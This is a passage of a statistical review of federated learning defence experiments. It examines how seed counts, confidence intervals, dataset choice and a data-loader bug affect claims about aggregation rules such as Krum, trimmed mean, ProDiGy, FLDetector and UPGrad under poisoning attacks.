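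The effect of label flipping, in which malicious clients swap labels in their training data, also varies by dataset. Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) studied this attack, also in intrusion detection, in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*. The damage ranged from severe to largely contained, depending on the dataset and the hyperparameters.

### Authors testing their own defence

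The study is a preprint, and its authors designed RepGuard, the defence that comes out best. Running more seeds doesn't correct for any extra effort that went into tuning it. The comparison is also narrower than the list of baselines suggests, since Krum, trimmed mean and another rule, FoolsGold, are listed but missing from the results tables. All runs use the same small network and the same kind of trigger.

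Tusar and Sazid reimplemented P4P, a competing defence from 2026 whose code is not public, from its published description. Their version classified no better than undefended FedAvg, but they do not claim that RepGuard is superior, because the fault may lie in their reconstruction. RepGuard itself left an ASR of 0.49 in the moderate regime, which fell to 0.12 when they gave the server the attacker's exact trigger to test clients with. They conclude that the near-zero ASRs in earlier work on such defences depended on this unrealistic knowledge.

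*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that flexibility in collecting and analysing data greatly increases false positives. One example is adding seeds after a pilot and stopping once the result is significant, a practice Motulsky simulated. Tusar and Sazid instead added seeds to a comparison that was already significant, found that it was no longer significant, and then required six seeds throughout.

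The published averages may still reflect some of the pilot's luck. If promising pilot results influenced which comparisons the authors emphasised, only the new seeds give an unbiased check. For RepGuard at alpha = 0.1, the three new runs average 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.18.

Six seeds may still be too few. Tusar and Sazid also tested an attacker who tries to make malicious models look normal to RepGuard. The ASR was 0.387 with this attacker and 0.398 with the standard one (p = 0.90), and they conclude that the adaptation does not raise it. The means and p-value imply a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.2 to 0.2, so adapting to RepGuard might still raise the ASR by up to about 20 percentage points.

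## Five seeds with large effects and few seeds with wide scatter: engine prognostics and ProDiGy

Six seeds were too few to settle most of Tusar and Sazid's comparisons, but five can be enough when two defences differ by several times the scatter between runs. Some defences differ by that much in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, an August 2026 preprint by Chinmoy Mitra and colleagues. Their model uses sensor readings to predict how many operating cycles an aircraft engine has left before it fails.

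The engines are simulated and come from NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*. The main experiments use two of its four groups, each with 100 engines for training and 100 for testing. In one group only the compressor degrades, while in the other the fan can degrade too. Mitra and colleagues measure the root-mean-square error of the predictions, which is between 16 and 19 cycles without attackers.

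### Two attackers among six clients

In the hardest test, two of six clients compute an honest update and multiply it by −10 before sending it. All six clients take part in all 50 rounds, so client sampling adds no randomness. The table gives the mean error and standard deviation over five seeds, with the 95% t-interval for the mean.

| Rule | Error in cycles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.03 ± 0.00 | – |
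| Trimmed mean | 84.02 ± 0.01 | 84.01 to 84.03 |
| Median | 37.27 ± 8.02 | 27.3 to 47.2 |
| Krum, f = 2 | 20.78 ± 1.24 | 19.2 to 22.3 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 20.56 ± 2.17 | 17.9 to 23.3 |

The next table compares each gap with the standard deviation of the difference, treating the runs of different rules as independent.

| Comparison | Gap | Gap in standard deviations | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
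| Trimmed mean and median | 46.8 | 5.8 | 36.8 to 56.7 |
| Median and Krum, f = 2 | 16.5 | 2.0 | 6.6 to 26.4 |
| Krum, f = 2 and f = 1 | 0.2 | 0.09 | −2.5 to 2.9 |

Five seeds thus support the ranking Krum, median, trimmed mean, even after Holm's correction for the three pairs of rules, but they are too few to rank the two versions of Krum. If the true gap between those versions were 0.22 cycles, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 1,000 seeds.

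The same five seeds are also too few to separate the trimmed mean, the median and Krum when only one of the six clients is malicious and multiplies its update by −10. Their errors are 19.5, 18.6 and 19.2 cycles, respectively. The largest gap, 0.9 cycles between the trimmed mean and the median, has an interval of −2.6 to 4.4 cycles, and detecting a gap of that size would take about 86 seeds.

A small difference can still be informative if its confidence interval is narrow enough. In an experiment with four clients, a backdoor reached an attack success rate of 94.9% against FedAvg, while the error on ordinary data rose from 16.59 cycles without an attack to 16.86 with one. Mitra and colleagues use a Wilcoxon test (p = 0.625) to support their claim that the error did not change. With five seeds, that test could not have given a p-value below 0.0625 however large the change, and they acknowledge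 its low power. A t-interval for the change, about −0.8 to 1.3 cycles, is better evidence that the harm to ordinary predictions was small.

The same clients are malicious under all five seeds, so none of these intervals is evidence about what would happen if other clients were malicious.

### A standard deviation of zero

At first sight, 84.03 ± 0.00 is the most precise result in the study. The likely reason for the missing scatter is that all the ruined models give the same answer. The test engines are the same in every run, and NASA publishes their true remaining lives with the data. If a model predicts the same number c for every engine, its error is

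√((c − m)² + v²)

where m and v are the mean and standard deviation of the true remaining lives. The seed does not appear in this formula, so all runs that collapse to the same c have exactly the same error.

Mitra and colleagues write that the collapsed models predict engines to be far healthier than they are, but their figures contradict this. They also score predictions with a NASA function that adds e^(d/10) − 1 when a model overestimates an engine's remaining life by d cycles, and e^(d/13) − 1 when it underestimates it by d cycles. If all 200 errors were overestimates, a root-mean-square error of 84.03 would imply a score of at least 892,000. The published score is about 710,000, so the models must have underestimated the remaining life of at least some engines. Both figures are compatible with a model that always predicts zero remaining cycles.

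A t-interval around five identical failures has no width, but it assumes normally distributed errors and doesn't show that collapse is certain. By the binomial limit for five runs, up to 45% of seeds might avoid the collapse. The trimmed mean also collapsed under all five seeds with four clients, and again with four clients on the two harder groups of engines. Fifteen collapses in fifteen runs lower the limit to 18%, if the runs are independent. The arithmetic of the trimmed mean is a stronger reason to expect the collapse.

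### Why two rules coincide with four clients

Mitra and colleagues set the trimmed mean to drop a quarter of the values at each end, rounded down, which is one value at each end with four clients. If the four values for a parameter are a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d, the trimmed mean and the median both equal (b + c)/2.

A quarter of six clients is 1.5, so the rule still drops one value at each end. For sorted values a to f, the trimmed mean is (b + c + d + e)/4 and the median is (c + d)/2.

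Suppose four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and two attackers send −11 and −9. The trimmed mean drops −11 and 1.2 and averages the rest to get −1.55, which moves the model in the wrong direction. The median is 0.85, a little below the honest mean of 1.0. With the same two attackers but only two honest clients, at 0.9 and 1.1, both rules give −4.05. This fits the results, in which both rules collapse with two attackers among four clients, but only the trimmed mean collapses with two among six.

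With four clients, the published results for the two rules, including the standard deviations, are identical under every attack. Mitra and colleagues explain that the rules compute the same statistic in this case, so running more seeds would not have separated them. With six clients, the results differ.

The 47-cycle gap at six clients comes from the trimmed mean's setting and is not evidence that the median is the better rule. With two attackers, the trimmed mean should drop at least two values from each end, but here it drops one. Dropping two from each end would leave only c and d, so the rule would again be identical to the median and would presumably have the same error of about 37 cycles. Five seeds are enough to show that the trimmed mean fails at this setting.

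### One bad seed in five

A large standard deviation can be as misleading as a standard deviation of zero. With four clients, one of them malicious, Krum's error was 23.81 ± 10.01 cycles under each of three attacks. A plot of the individual runs shows errors near 19 for four seeds and near 41 for the fifth, so no run was close to the mean. Because the error was the same under all three attacks, Krum was probably choosing an honest client with a poor model under the fifth seed, rather than the attacker.

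With two attackers among the four clients, the result was almost the same, 23.97 ± 9.92. Mitra and colleagues give a 95% interval of 11.66 to 36.28 for this mean. The lower end is implausible, because their model had an error of 13.77 even when trained on all the data in one place with no attackers. The interval extends that low because one run was far above the rest, and the formula widens the interval equally on both sides of the mean.

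The bad seed doesn't change the ranking, because even its error is about half the 84-cycle error of the collapsed rules. How often bad seeds occur is much less certain, since one bad seed in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

With six clients and one attacker, Krum's standard deviation under the same three attacks was only 1.49. Having more clients may have made Krum's results more consistent across seeds. But if one seed in five still gave a bad result, an experiment with five seeds would have a 33% chance of including no bad ones, and the published standard deviation would be just as small.

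### ProDiGy's three seeds

The results scatter much more widely in *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025), which proposes a defence against colluding clients. ProDiGy multiplies two scores for each client. The first is high if the client's update is close to other clients' updates, not counting its very nearest and farthest neighbours. The second is low if the updates around it are suspiciously alike, because colluding clients often send nearly identical updates. The server ignores the f clients with the lowest products and averages the other updates, using the products as weights.

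On FEMNIST, Ergisi and colleagues ran each configuration with three seeds. The table shows percent accuracy with 20 clients, six of them malicious. In "A Little Is Enough", the attackers send the honest mean shifted by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation. In "Fall of Empires", they send a negative multiple of the honest mean, here at most 0.1 times its size. The competing rules have an extra first step that replaces each update with an average over its nearest neighbours. Centered clipping limits how far each update can pull the result from the previous round's.

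| Defence | A Little Is Enough | Fall of Empires | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProDiGy | 82.85 ± 0.37 | 82.35 ± 0.47 | 77.47 ± 0.12 |
| Krum | 5.34 ± 1.10 | 26.19 ± 31.68 | 79.11 ± 1.64 |
| Median | 5.38 ± 1.13 | 71.63 ± 1.42 | 78.98 ± 2.07 |
| Centered clipping | 79.82 ± 1.04 | 77.47 ± 0.84 | 69.02 ± 1.61 |

The figures after "±" are smaller than the usual standard deviation. The median's 5.38 ± 1.13 fits three runs at 6.18, 6.18 and 3.78, but only if the sum of squared deviations is divided by three, the number of runs, instead of two. Accuracies of 6.18 and 3.78 both appear elsewhere in the results with a spread of 0.00, presumably because ruined models give every image the same label. With three runs, the usual standard deviation is 1.22 times the published one, so a t-interval calculated from the published figure will be too narrow.

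With this adjustment, ProDiGy's lead over Krum under A Little Is Enough is 77.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 74 to 81. Three seeds are ample because the gap is 55 times the standard deviation of the difference. Under Fall of Empires, the lead is 56 points, but that is only 1.4 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from −40 to 153 points, and its upper end is impossible because accuracies cannot differ by more than 100 points.

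That absurd interval comes from applying a normal model to two clusters. Krum's 26.19 ± 31.68 is consistent with two runs near 3.8% and one near 71%. If those were the results, ProDiGy beat Krum under all three seeds, but we still don't know how often Krum collapses. With only one of three runs avoiding collapse, the true rate of avoiding it could be anywhere from 0.8% to 91%.

### Are few repetitions to blame?

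Ergisi and colleagues take the large standard deviations as a sign of unreliable robustness, which seems right. But they also call these deviations "mainly attributable to the limited number of repetitions". Few repetitions make an estimated standard deviation uncertain but do not make it large. With three runs, the true value may be half the estimate or six times it. Dividing by the number of runs makes the estimate too small, since with three runs the estimated variance is on average two-thirds of the true variance.

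ProDiGy is a useful control because it had the same three repetitions as its competitors, but its standard deviation on FEMNIST never exceeded 1.80 points, while theirs reached 38.77.

The two clusters better explain the large standard deviations. If a share p of runs reaches 71% and the rest end at 3.8%, the standard deviation is 67.2·√(p(1 − p)), which is between 20 and 34 points for any p between 10% and 90%. More runs would give more precise estimates of the mean and of p, but even with 300 runs the standard deviation would stay close to the formula's value.

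Ergisi and colleagues could be right about an individual configuration. If Krum collapsed in only 5% of runs, the true standard deviation would be about 15 points, but three runs that happened to include one collapse would give a standard deviation of 32. Such bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because thirteen FEMNIST results have a standard deviation above 20 points, all under the A Little Is Enough or Fall of Empires attacks.

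The CIFAR-10 experiments by Ergisi and colleagues suggest that scatter also depends on whether clients use local momentum, which means sending a running average of their recent updates. With 20 clients, four of them flipping signs, the standard deviation fell from 15.1 points without momentum to 2.9 with it for the trimmed mean, and from 12.5 to 2.4 for centered clipping. Ergisi and colleagues also note that momentum makes training under this attack more stable. The number of repetitions can't explain the change, because there were three seeds both with and without momentum. But with so few seeds, each comparison would show a ratio this large in either direction about 7% of the time by chance, if results were normally distributed and momentum had no effect on their spread.

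### The worst case over attacks

Ergisi and colleagues rank defences by worst-case accuracy. For each defence, they average accuracy over the runs under each attack, then take the lowest average. In the table above, this is 77.47% for ProDiGy, under sign flipping, and 5.34% for Krum.

Like the worst-result leaderboard discussed earlier, this measure penalises scatter, and the penalty can be large when runs occasionally collapse. Suppose a defence reaches 85% accuracy in nine-tenths of runs and 5% in the rest, independently under each of five attacks. Its true average is 77% under every attack. With three runs per attack, its worst-case score would average 60%. A defence that reaches 77% in every run has the same average accuracy but would score 77%.

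The penalty matters little when one attack is clearly the worst. On FEMNIST, nearly every competitor collapses in all of its runs under at least one attack, so scatter does not explain its low score. ProDiGy leads there in worst-case accuracy by more than 45 points in every setting, and usually by more than 70.

The lead is less certain on CIFAR-10 with alpha = 0.1, 20 clients and no momentum. ProDiGy's worst-case accuracy exceeds that of its best competitor by 6.5, 14.5 and 16.2 points when 10%, 20% and 30% of clients are malicious. The 95% intervals for these leads are about −2 to 15, −12 to 41 and −24 to 56. ProDiGy is ahead in all three cases, but none of the leads is significant by itself. ProDiGy also has the lowest mean accuracy of the six defences under sign flipping at all three shares of malicious clients, which the worst-case ranking does not show.

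Mitra and colleagues select results in a way that has the opposite effect, reporting each run at the round with the best score on the test set. Taking the best of 50 rounds helps a method more if its results fluctuate more from round to round, although they argue that a rule applied to every method cannot favour one of them.

Scatter is worth measuring because a hospital or an airline may train its model only once, and the attacker chooses the attack. A defence that always reaches 77% is then safer than one with the same average and a one-in-ten chance of collapse. But the minimum of averages measures scatter badly, because the penalty depends on the number of runs. In the example, the unreliable defence scores 60% with three runs per attack and 69% with fifteen. With enough runs, its score would approach 77% and the two defences would tie, although one still collapses in a tenth of its runs.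 The share of runs that collapse under each attack, or a low percentile of the individual accuracies, would distinguish them however many seeds the experimenter used.

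## Three defences moved from MNIST to other datasets

Running more seeds shows how often a defence collapses on one dataset, but not whether it would collapse on another. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan and colleagues, February 2025) tested three published defences on up to four image datasets to find out how much the dataset matters. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) had already tested two of the three, and reports some figures that the later paper omits.

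MNIST is the easiest of the four datasets. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing. The other two are CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, which has 62 classes.

### The defences and the results

The first defence is the trimmed mean. The second, from *FLDetector* (2022), tries to identify malicious clients during training. In each round, the server predicts a client's update from its previous one and from how the global model has changed since. A client's suspicion score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates over recent rounds. The server clusters the scores, removes the clients in the cluster with the highest scores and restarts training.

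The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after the server has identified the attackers. Simply retraining without them would take the remaining clients a lot of computation, so FedRecover estimates most of their new updates from stored old ones. The server asks clients for exact updates only in the first and last rounds and at regular intervals in between.

In the main tests, 20% of clients are malicious. They use the Stat-Opt attack, in which they work out which way the honest clients are moving each parameter and push it the other way.

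| Dataset | Accuracy lost with the trimmed mean | Malicious clients missed by FLDetector | FedRecover's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 points | None | 1 point |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 to 27 points, depending on the partition | None | 2.5 points |
| FEMNIST | 17 points | All | 11 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 points | Not tested | 19 points |

The shortfall is the gap between FedRecover's accuracy and that of a model trained without an attack. On MNIST, for example, the attack cut accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%.

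In 2025, Khan and colleagues wrote that with trimmed mean, MNIST accuracy drops by less than 1% and the losses peak at 50% on CIFAR-10. These figures don't match the accuracies they gave in 2023, which fall from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. The 50% is therefore probably the accuracy that remained, not the loss.

### Why an easy dataset might protect a defence

Khan and colleagues propose that on easy tasks the honest updates lie close together, so malicious ones stand out. On harder or more uneven data the honest updates spread out, and a malicious one can be hard to distinguish from them.

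The spread of the honest values affects the trimmed mean even if the rule removes every malicious value. Suppose eight honest clients send evenly spaced values with a mean of 1.0 and two attackers send very low ones. The rule drops the two lowest values, which are the attackers', and the two highest, which are honest. It then averages the six lowest honest values, so the result falls below 1.0 by an amount that grows with the spread.

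| Gap between neighbouring honest values | Range of honest values | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.93 to 1.07 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −6 to 8 | −1.0 |

The attackers barely slow the model down in the first case but reverse its direction in the last. The damage grows in proportion to the spread of the honest values.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from tests in which Khan and colleagues used only Fashion-MNIST and varied how its images were divided among clients. One method, which they call FCJ, sorts the clients into one group per class. Each group receives a fraction b of the images of its assigned class, the other groups share the rest, and the clients within a group divide their images evenly. With ten classes, b = 0.1 gives every group the same mix. The other method draws the partition from a Dirichlet distribution.

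| Partition | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under Stat-Opt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCJ, b = 0.1 | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| FCJ, b = 0.9 | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Dirichlet, alpha = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Dirichlet, alpha = 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 points |

The partition hardly matters without an attack. Under attack, results for the two most uneven partitions differ by 16 points, although the two are about equally uneven when measured by the standard deviation of a client's share of a label. With 100 clients, that share averages 1%. Its standard deviation is 2.7 points for FCJ at b = 0.9 and 3.0 points for a Dirichlet partition at alpha = 0.1, if the program draws the shares label by label.

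The main difference is that under FCJ every client has nine others with nearly the same mix of images, while under the Dirichlet partition each client has a different mix. The Dirichlet partition also makes the clients' datasets very different in size, with a standard deviation almost as large as the mean, so the test can't show whether the unusual mixes or the unequal sizes do more harm. If a paper describes its data only as "non-IID", the usual term for an uneven partition, readers can't tell which method it used.

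### Results that the explanation does not cover

FedRecover's losses must have another cause, because no malicious clients took part in the recovery in these tests. Even when there had been no attack, FedRecover ended 3 points short on FEMNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues attribute this to estimation errors, which grow when clients' models drift further from the global model.

FLDetector's failure on FEMNIST is harder to explain. According to *FLDetector*'s code page, the method accurately detected malicious clients on three benchmark datasets, and the code includes a script for FEMNIST, so the dataset alone cannot explain the failure. Khan and colleagues made the task harder by slightly perturbing the images or the labels, and their settings may have differed in other ways. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that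 FLDetector often fails to detect attackers, and likewise attributes this to unevenly divided data.

An attack designed against FLDetector reverses the expected order of the datasets. Each malicious client sends roughly the update the server will predict, plus a small harmful change. The table gives the share of malicious clients that FLDetector missed when 20% of clients were malicious. Under FedSGD, a client computes only one gradient per round, unlike under FedAvg.

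| Dataset | Missed under FedSGD | Missed under FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 100% |

Against this attack, FLDetector did worse on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Under FedSGD on MNIST, its flags would have led the server to exclude 36 honest clients (45% of them) and keep all 20 attackers. MNIST is therefore easier to defend only under particular combinations of attack and defence, and Khan and colleagues are wrong to call it "intrinsically robust". Cao and colleagues' attack is further evidence, since it reduced a digit-recognition model that used Krum to random guessing.

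### How much of the difference is due to the dataset

In the FedRecover tests, several other things changed along with the dataset.

| Dataset | Clients (malicious) | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 (20) | Small convolutional | FedSGD, 2,000 rounds |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 (20) | Small convolutional | FedSGD, 2,000 rounds |
| FEMNIST | 300 (60) | Small convolutional | FedAvg, 200 rounds |
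| CIFAR-10 | 100 (20) | ResNet-20 | FedAvg, 100 rounds |

With the trimmed mean on MNIST, the Stat-Opt attack reduced accuracy by 12 points under FedSGD but only 2 under FedAvg, which needed 50 rounds. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to faster training, which gives the attackers less time. The 12-point loss is fairly close to the 17 points lost on FEMNIST under FedAvg, so the small loss on MNIST under FedAvg depends partly on training quickly.

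For FedRecover, this difference probably makes the effect of the dataset look smaller than it is. FedRecover restored accuracy completely on MNIST when the clients used FedAvg, so the slower method put MNIST at a disadvantage. The schedule of exact updates also favoured the harder datasets because, by the paper's formula, clients sent exact updates in at least 11% of rounds on MNIST, 17% on FEMNIST and 32% on CIFAR-10.

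However, the size of the shortfall depends on FedRecover's settings. On FEMNIST, Khan and colleagues found in 2023 that asking clients for exact updates every three rounds instead of every five raised accuracy from 74% to 81%, one point below the 82% target. But clients then send exact updates in about 85 of the 200 rounds, and training from scratch for 85 rounds does at least as well. FedRecover can therefore work on FEMNIST, but with this setting it saves nothing compared with training from scratch.

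This weakens the claim in the abstract of *FedRecover* that four datasets show the method to be accurate and efficient. According to Khan and colleagues, only one figure in that paper covers all four, and the paper's other results are for MNIST. They could not obtain the code for FedRecover, so they wrote their own version. Their results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST matched the published ones, which makes a programming error less likely but does not show that they tuned the method equally well for the other datasets.

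Comparing MNIST with Fashion-MNIST comes closest to isolating the effect of the dataset. The two have the same image size, number of images and number of classes, and the clients used the same network and training method on both, with only the learning rate changed. FedRecover fell short by 1 point on MNIST and 2.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### How many runs the re-evaluation used

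Khan and colleagues do not report the number of runs, the seeds or any error bars. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, the share missed in a single round of detection must be a multiple of 10%, but the reported share for CIFAR-10 under FedAvg is 67%. They may have averaged over several runs or used a different number of clients.

Under attack, the trimmed mean lost 32 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2 on MNIST. If every accuracy came from a single run, the 30-point difference between these losses depends on four runs, one with and one without an attack on each dataset. If the runs are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the difference has a standard deviation of 2σ and would be significant at the 5% level as long as σ is below 7.7 points.

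Accuracy varies much less than that in ordinary training, but it may not under attack. In experiments by Ergisi and colleagues, the trimmed mean's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 15.1 points under a different attack. A single pair of runs would therefore leave some doubt. In a second test on CIFAR-10 with another network, AlexNet, Stat-Opt reduced accuracy by 28 points, from 70.8% to 42.7%. Chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain such large losses with both networks.

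FLDetector missed all 60 malicious clients on FEMNIST, but this is weaker evidence than 60 independent misses, which would put its detection rate below 5% at 95% confidence. FLDetector clusters all the clients at once, and if it finds only one cluster, it removes nobody. The 60 misses then come from one decision and count as one observation. Khan and colleagues repeated the test with both kinds of perturbation and both training methods, and FLDetector missed every attacker each time. Even if these four failures were independent, they would be compatible with a method that works in up to 53% of runs.

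The smallest differences carry almost no information. The 2023 paper reports post-attack accuracy on MNIST as 80% in the main text and 76% in the appendix, though both passages refer to the same figure. This 4-point discrepancy is four times FedRecover's shortfall on MNIST.

### What fifty defence papers tested

Khan and colleagues also surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six common pitfalls: easy datasets, evenly divided data, slow training methods, unrealistic deployments, weak attacks, and reporting only overall accuracy. Their list does not include too few repeated runs.

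Their figures for MNIST are inconsistent. In the abstract they write that around 30% of the papers use only MNIST, but in the main text they write only that MNIST makes up 30% of the works. In 2023 they wrote that 30% base most of their conclusions on MNIST alone, which is probably what the figure means. The 2023 paper lists the choices of all 50 papers, so readers can count them.

| Practice | Share in the text | Count from the 2023 list |
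|---|---|---|
| Uses MNIST | – | 35 (70%) |
| Uses only MNIST | About 30% in the 2025 abstract | 7 (14%) |
| Uses FEMNIST | 20% | 13 (26%) |
| Divides data evenly in at least some tests | About 50% | At least 22 (44%) |
| Uses FedSGD in at least some tests | About 40% | 21 (42%) |
| Uses only simple attacks | About 40% | 11 (22%) |

The simple attacks are random noise, flipped labels, flipped signs and flipped bits. Three more papers use only these and similar attacks, such as uniform noise, and including them would raise the last count to 14. The list also appears to have at least one error. It gives FLDetector's dataset as Fashion-MNIST instead of MNIST, but the method's code has a script for MNIST. The survey is good evidence that MNIST, evenly partitioned data and weak attacks are common, but its percentages are approximate.

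Reporting only overall accuracy can make an uneven dataset look safer than it is. When Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the trimmed mean's overall accuracy under attack rose from 43% to 48%. The average accuracy per class was only 27%. The overall figure was higher because accuracy on the one large class stayed much higher than on the rest.

No comparable count of repeated runs seems to exist for defence papers. The closest is a rough survey of deep learning papers in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018). Of 194 papers at ICLR 2017, 11 mentioned terms related to hypothesis testing and 11 contained the phrase "confidence interval". Reporting habits may have changed since, partly because some conferences now ask authors whether they report error bars.

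*MARS* (2025), which proposes a backdoor defence, reports using the same random seed for all defences to make the comparison fair. Sharing a seed can help pair the results, but it does not provide error bars. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, by contrast, each of the five seeds controls the partition, client sampling, batch order and initial weights, so the reported scatter includes variation from all four.

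*Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) compares partitioning methods with a single seed, because preliminary runs had shown that results varied much less between seeds than between methods. It uses three seeds to compare aggregation methods, where the differences are smaller. This is a sensible way to save computation if the preliminary runs covered the conditions in which results vary most.

### What one dataset can establish

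A failure on an easy dataset is usually more informative than a success. If a defence for general use fails on MNIST under an attack it should withstand, there is little reason to trust it on harder data. FLDetector's results on CIFAR-10 show that such a defence might still do better on harder data, but its designers would have to demonstrate that.

A success on one dataset shows that the defence can work, and repeated runs can show how reliably it works on that task. This may be enough for an organisation whose own data resemble the dataset. Testing on one dataset also allows a fair comparison between defences there, although their ranking may change on another, as it did between the intrusion-detection datasets in *When Does Trust Help?*.

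Even a success of this kind must be compared with a run without the defence. If the plain mean also lost only 2 points on MNIST, the result would not show that the trimmed mean helped. Khan and colleagues found such a case in a language task built from posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users. The attack did serious damage when 20% of the users were malicious, but had no effect on the plain mean when fewer than 2% were. With so few malicious users, any defence that leaves ordinary training intact would look successful.

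The limits for runs without a failure also apply to datasets. A defence that works on one dataset could still fail on up to 95% of others, however many seeds the experimenter runs. Lowering that limit to 25% would take 11 datasets without a failure. The calculation also assumes that researchers draw datasets at random, but they choose familiar ones.

More realistic experiments may make the problem worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested attacks in which malicious clients take part only when the server happens to select them, and in which clients differ in data, computing power and connection quality. Under these conditions, the attacks' success depended more on the dataset and was less stable, so experimenters would need more datasets and more runs on each.

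## A gain in ten of ten seeds that a change in data handling removed

Khan and colleagues changed the dataset and reached different conclusions about the same defences. In a November 2026 study, Gwardys and colleagues kept the dataset and the seeds but changed one option in the code that feeds images to the clients, which removed an accuracy gain that had appeared under all ten seeds. Their study compares two ways of combining honest updates, with no attackers, but a comparison of defences can go wrong in the same way.

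### The rule and the comparison

Honest clients with different data can send conflicting updates, meaning updates more than 90° apart. A small step along one update then tends to raise the other client's loss (the error that training tries to reduce). Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, proposed UPGrad, a rule that avoids such steps. It replaces each update with the nearest vector that conflicts with none of the updates, then averages these vectors. If every update points in the direction that lowers its client's loss fastest, a small step along this average raises no client's loss, to first order.

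Suppose that two clients with equal amounts of data send the updates (3, 0) and (−1, 2) for a model with two parameters. The nearest vectors to these that conflict with neither update are (2.4, 1.2) and (0, 2), respectively, so UPGrad returns their average, (1.2, 1.6). The plain mean, (1, 1), also conflicts with neither update, so UPGrad can change the mean even when the mean wouldn't harm either client.

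UPGrad's result in this example is also 41% longer than the mean. A longer step acts like a higher learning rate, and in the experiments UPGrad's output was up to three times as long as the mean. Gwardys and colleagues therefore shortened it to the length of the mean. They also weighted clients by the amount of their data, as in FedAvg, so the two methods differed only in the direction of the step. Each seed set the initial model weights and the data partition for both methods, and the server added updates in a fixed order.

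The experiments used two partitions of CIFAR-10 and one of Oxford-IIIT Pet, which contains cat and dog photographs in 37 classes. All clients took part in every round. The table gives test accuracy with the 90% interval that an equivalence test uses.

| Data | Seeds | FedAvg | UPGrad | Gain in points | Seeds with a gain | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 clients, alpha = 0.5 | 15 | 56.72% | 57.51% | +0.78 | 14 | 0.55 to 1.01 |
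| CIFAR-10, 5 clients with two classes each | 15 | 38.94% | 38.71% | −0.23 | 6 | −0.66 to 0.20 |
| Pet, 20 clients, alpha = 0.5 | 10 | 80.66% | 81.18% | +0.52 | 10 | 0.33 to 0.71 |

Gwardys and colleagues regard 0.5 points as the smallest difference worth acting on. The first CIFAR-10 interval is entirely above 0.5, so the gain is probably large enough to matter. The Pet interval excludes zero but includes 0.5, so the gain may be too small to matter. With two classes per client, the interval includes zero and extends below −0.5, so it establishes neither a difference nor equivalence.

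The Pet result looked secure. Its sign test gave p = 0.002, the smallest value possible with ten seeds. It remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 21 tests (seven measures of accuracy and fairness in each of the three configurations), which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/21 = 0.0024. Eight of the 21 tests had p-values below 0.05, and only Pet and three others met the stricter threshold. All four were tests of average accuracy, not of fairness measures such as the accuracy of the worst-off client.

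### The photographs that no client used

Clients train on their images in batches, which contained 64 images in the Pet experiment. If a client's images do not divide evenly into batches, the last batch is smaller. PyTorch's data loader discards this smaller batch if the "drop_last" option is on and uses it otherwise (*torch.utils.data*, 2025). The option is off by default, but Gwardys and colleagues had turned it on. A client with 150 training images would then train on two batches of 64 and skip the other 22.

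This usually does little harm, because shuffling before each pass puts different images in the last batch. But here the program reset each client's random number generators at the start of every round, using only the run's seed and the client's number. Each client made one pass per round, so it got the same shuffle every time and skipped the same images in all 40 rounds. Including the round number in the reset, as in the scheme from *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning*, would have changed the order each round and kept the runs repeatable.

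A client loses about half a batch of training images on average. In the Pet experiment, about 30 of roughly 145 images per client went unused, or 20.7% of all the training data. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, only about 16 of 2,000 images per client went unused, or 0.8%.

Gwardys and colleagues repeated the Pet comparison with the same ten seeds and every training image. FedAvg's accuracy rose by 6.13 points, about twelve times the gain originally attributed to UPGrad. UPGrad's lead fell from 0.52 to 0.07 points, with six of ten seeds in its favour (p = 0.32). The two methods were equivalent to within 0.5 points in an equivalence test (p < 0.001).

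They also tested the change in the lead directly and found it significant (−0.46 points, p < 0.001). This test is necessary because a gain can be significant in one experiment and not in another by chance, even if the true gain is the same in both.

UPGrad may still have some advantage. Its test loss was still lower under every seed. Its lead in accuracy, averaged over the clients' own validation images, was 0.35 points (p = 0.006), down from 0.68, although this p-value would not be significant after correction for 21 tests.

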